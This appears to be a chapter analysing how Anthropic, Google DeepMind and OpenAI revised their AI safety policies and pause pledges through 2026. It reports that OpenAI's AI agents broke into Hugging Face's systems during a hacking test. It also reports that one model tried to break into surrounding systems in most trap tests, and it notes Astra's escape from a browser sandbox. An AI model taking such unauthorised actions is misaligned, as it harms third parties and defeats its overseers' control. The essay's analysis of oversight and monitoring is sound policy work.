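Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses from the first year in its public log of changes to the policy. It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced some of its tests of independent action without amending the policy, though an ambiguous passage may have required an amendment. Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. In one field, the tests were not designed to provide the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

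Outsiders could hardly have discovered most of this, so the admission is some evidence of good faith. But one lesson Anthropic drew was that the policy needed more flexibility. The second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), allowed six months instead of three between full rounds of tests and dropped the fixed margin.

The new version was stricter in another respect, because it required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was well below it. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company or dramatically speed up progress.

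Anthropic moved pausing later in its plan for responding to danger. If the required safeguards were not ready, it would first try temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or delete it. It would not train another model as capable as the one that had caused the concern until the company's security was adequate. Anthropic expected to need to withdraw or delete a model only rarely.

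Each version also had an exception for the conduct of others, and the second was much wider:

| | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | A "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state | Any other developer of advanced AI |
| How serious the danger must be | Global catastrophe is imminent unless somebody stops that actor | The other developer poses a serious risk to the world |
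| Why Anthropic may loosen its rules | AI would help in the defence | Anthropic would add little to the existing risk |
| What Anthropic must do | Consult governments and publish its case as far as possible | Acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and press the American government to regulate |

The first exception would have let Anthropic help to stop a catastrophe, and the second would have let it keep up with a careless competitor. The reasoning behind the second can be sound if joining a race that would continue anyway adds little danger, as in the earlier example of two developers. But Anthropic would have estimated the added danger itself, and it had an interest in finding it small.

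### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic promised in 2023 to define the tests for level 4 before it trained a level 3 model. It dropped that commitment in version 2.1 of the policy, in March 2025, saying that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. The same version added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons.

On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the level 3 security requirement so that Anthropic no longer had to protect its models against theft by sophisticated insiders, such as its most skilled engineers. Anthropic said that the weapons threat at this level came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that these people were more likely to bypass a released model's safeguards than to get a stolen model.

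Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards, as a precaution. The pledge did not require a pause because the safeguards, including programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, were ready. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) judged that the cost of the safeguards to the company had been reasonable.

The revision of 14 May shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such episodes. Anthropic gave a plausible technical reason for relaxing the requirement, but it made the change days before it had to comply, as a company would if it feared missing the deadline.

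Because the safeguards were affordable, meeting the requirement reveals little about whether Anthropic would have kept a more expensive promise. Suppose outsiders think a developer is equally likely to keep all its promises or only the cheap ones. If the second kind of developer would meet a cheap requirement nine times in ten, seeing the requirement met raises outsiders' confidence that the developer keeps all its promises from 50 per cent to only about 53. If the second kind would accept a costly halt only one time in ten, seeing such a halt would raise that confidence to about 91 per cent.

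### How version 3.0 replaced the pledge

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing all the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, similar to the one it would have had to publish if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic therefore acted without waiting for proof that the threshold had been crossed, though the precaution it took was only a report.

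The other half of the threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, would have demanded more of Anthropic, which had expected it to require security strong enough to keep out hostile states. Two weeks after the announcement about Claude Opus 4.6, the company replaced the whole scheme. If the more demanding threshold was close by then, the timing resembles the earlier example in which a company withdraws its pledge late and keeps most of the trust the pledge has earned.

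Anthropic gave much the same reasons for the change as Karnofsky. It added that RAND, an American research institute, considered it not yet possible to defend models against the most capable states. Anthropic could have kept the pledge by writing undemanding rules for levels 4 and 5, which it had left largely undefined, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. The existence of this option shows that a promise to meet future standards does little to bind a company that will write those standards itself.

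Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that automate AI research, it recommends that every developer make a strong case that even hostile states could not steal a model, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse one, and that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic's own plan includes security research, detailed logs of its development work, tests of its models' behaviour and published risk reports. The company does not promise that these steps will meet the recommended standard, or that it will wait until they do.

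Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. But it reversed its position on rivals. If it thinks the overall risk from AI systems like its own is high, it may now justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' systems pose the danger anyway. It must then publish the comparison with its competitors, and both the board and the Trust must approve if the argument plays a major role in the decision.

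The threshold for AI research also changed, more than once:

| Version | A model crosses the threshold if |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | It could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up progress |
| February 2026 | It could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation |

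Being able to do the work of one junior researcher no longer counts as a trigger, so a model can now do more before it crosses the threshold. The July definition is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which explains what doubled progress means. If more computing power and better methods each multiply the effective scale of training by three in a normal year, that scale grows ninefold. Doubled progress would fit two such years into one, an 81-fold increase.

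Anthropic compares the pace of progress with the fastest sustained progress it observed before AI contributed much to the research. Suppose that earlier pace was ninefold a year, and that slower growth in computing power would now reduce it to threefold without AI's help. AI systems that restored the ninefold pace would have doubled the speed of research, because ninefold is two threefold steps, but progress would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic chose this result deliberately because it wants the threshold to mark the point at which AI systems start to improve themselves at an ever faster rate. It admits that this point has proved hard to define.

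Anthropic's smaller revisions in 2026 strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April it gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped sharing completely uncensored reports with all regular staff and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. It also committed to disclose every passage it removes from the published versions.

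### What other developers promised

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, pledged to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Most of the leading developers had therefore pledged to halt, but each company chose its own thresholds and faced no penalty for ignoring or raising them.

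Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework the same month. If a model neared a dangerous ability before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or take other steps such as more precise testing. In a February 2025 revision, the company described some of the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. Anthropic, which had made much more emphatic promises, reached a similar position a year later.

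OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version required adequate safeguards before release for models that reached the High level, and during development as well for those that reached Critical. If a model reached Critical before OpenAI had specified what safeguards would be adequate at that level, OpenAI was to halt further development. This version also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the danger. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's.

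### OpenAI at its highest threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release, was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical, the level at which its framework required safeguards during development. The break-in therefore happened below that threshold, which, like the capital rule for banks, came too late to prevent the damage.

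On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI extended its monitoring and paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls.

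OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August and revealed that the company had stopped other work as well. Much of it was reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The two announcements, and a third on 1 September, describe these halts:

| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | Length | Did a written threshold require it? |
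|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | The Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI soon restored a restricted way to run code, then cleared each kind of work separately | No, it decided after the incident |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The break-in | Two weeks | No, it decided after the incident |
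| Work on Astra that did not meet the new controls | The finding that Astra might be at Critical | Until the work met them; much was still stopped on 18 August | Yes, but OpenAI wrote the controls at the time |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, for future versions of Astra | The break-in and the evidence about Astra | Until 28 August | Only in part |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | The same | Still on hold on 1 September | Only in part |

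OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100 per cent on a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. In a newer test based on 20 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with human experts, it escaped from a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer itself.

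OpenAI concluded in the same announcement that its safeguards were good enough for release and began releasing Astra two days later, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to a small group. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would break into surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in in 56 per cent of these tests and Astra in none.

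Whether OpenAI kept its written promise depends on when it specified an adequate standard. It introduced stricter controls as soon as it suspected that Astra was at Critical, and allowed work that met them to continue. If those controls were the missing standard, the duty to halt ended almost as soon as it arose. If they were not, the 2025 edition called for a wider halt than the one that took place. None of the three announcements mentions that clause. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test what Astra could do, but it decided for itself that the safeguards were sufficient.

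The episode is still better evidence of restraint than silence would have been. OpenAI declared the threshold reached, although outsiders could not easily have proved it, and began taking precautions while it was still unsure. It did not use the clause about rivals as a reason to relax. OpenAI also has to keep paying for the new monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

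But declaring that the threshold had been reached was a much smaller setback for OpenAI than an open-ended halt would have been. The company restarted its largest training run three weeks after the first announcement about Astra, and four days before it formally placed the model at Critical. The earlier calculation about concealment suggests that a developer will declare a crossing more readily if it only has to add safeguards that it can provide. A developer that would refuse to stop for a year might be willing to stop for two weeks, which is about 8 per cent of a six-month lead.

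The two-week pause is harder to interpret because no promise covered it. It shows that a developer can halt valuable work after an accident, when the danger is no longer hypothetical and another accident would be embarrassing. To keep a halt pledge, a developer would have to make the same decision before anything had gone wrong.

OpenAI adopted one automatic rule for stopping. When its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert its safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Uncertainty therefore leads to a stop, as it did under Anthropic's 2024 policy. The rule is fairly easy to follow because it interrupts one task at a time, and staff can resume the task after checking it. Stopping the development of a whole model costs far more and may last until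 somebody solves an open research problem.

### Stopping only if the others do

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. In version 3.0, each applies only to highly capable models, meaning those that cross the new threshold for AI research:

- If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
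- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

A pause under the first promise can last no longer than Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead and needed a year to make its model safe, it could resume within six months with the work unfinished. The second promise resembles the conditional halt described earlier, which works only if it is binding and each company can see what the other is doing. But Anthropic can revise its promise, and it has to judge the safety of models that it may not be able to inspect.

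Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation sceptics consider most likely. After readers asked about such cases, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. By July it had added to the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where neither promise applied. This wording does not give outsiders a commitment they can hold the company to.

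OpenAI's halts were a weak test of whether a rival would respond. The company first described its two-week pause publicly on 18 August, in the past tense, so competitors who relied on its announcements could not have matched the pause while it lasted.

The joint slowdown that Dario Amodei called for in September 2026 could bring about the second of Anthropic's two cases, in which every serious competitor is taking strong precautions. To rely on the slowdown, each company would need evidence about the others' unreleased models, and collecting that evidence jointly could expose the companies to antitrust claims like those described earlier.
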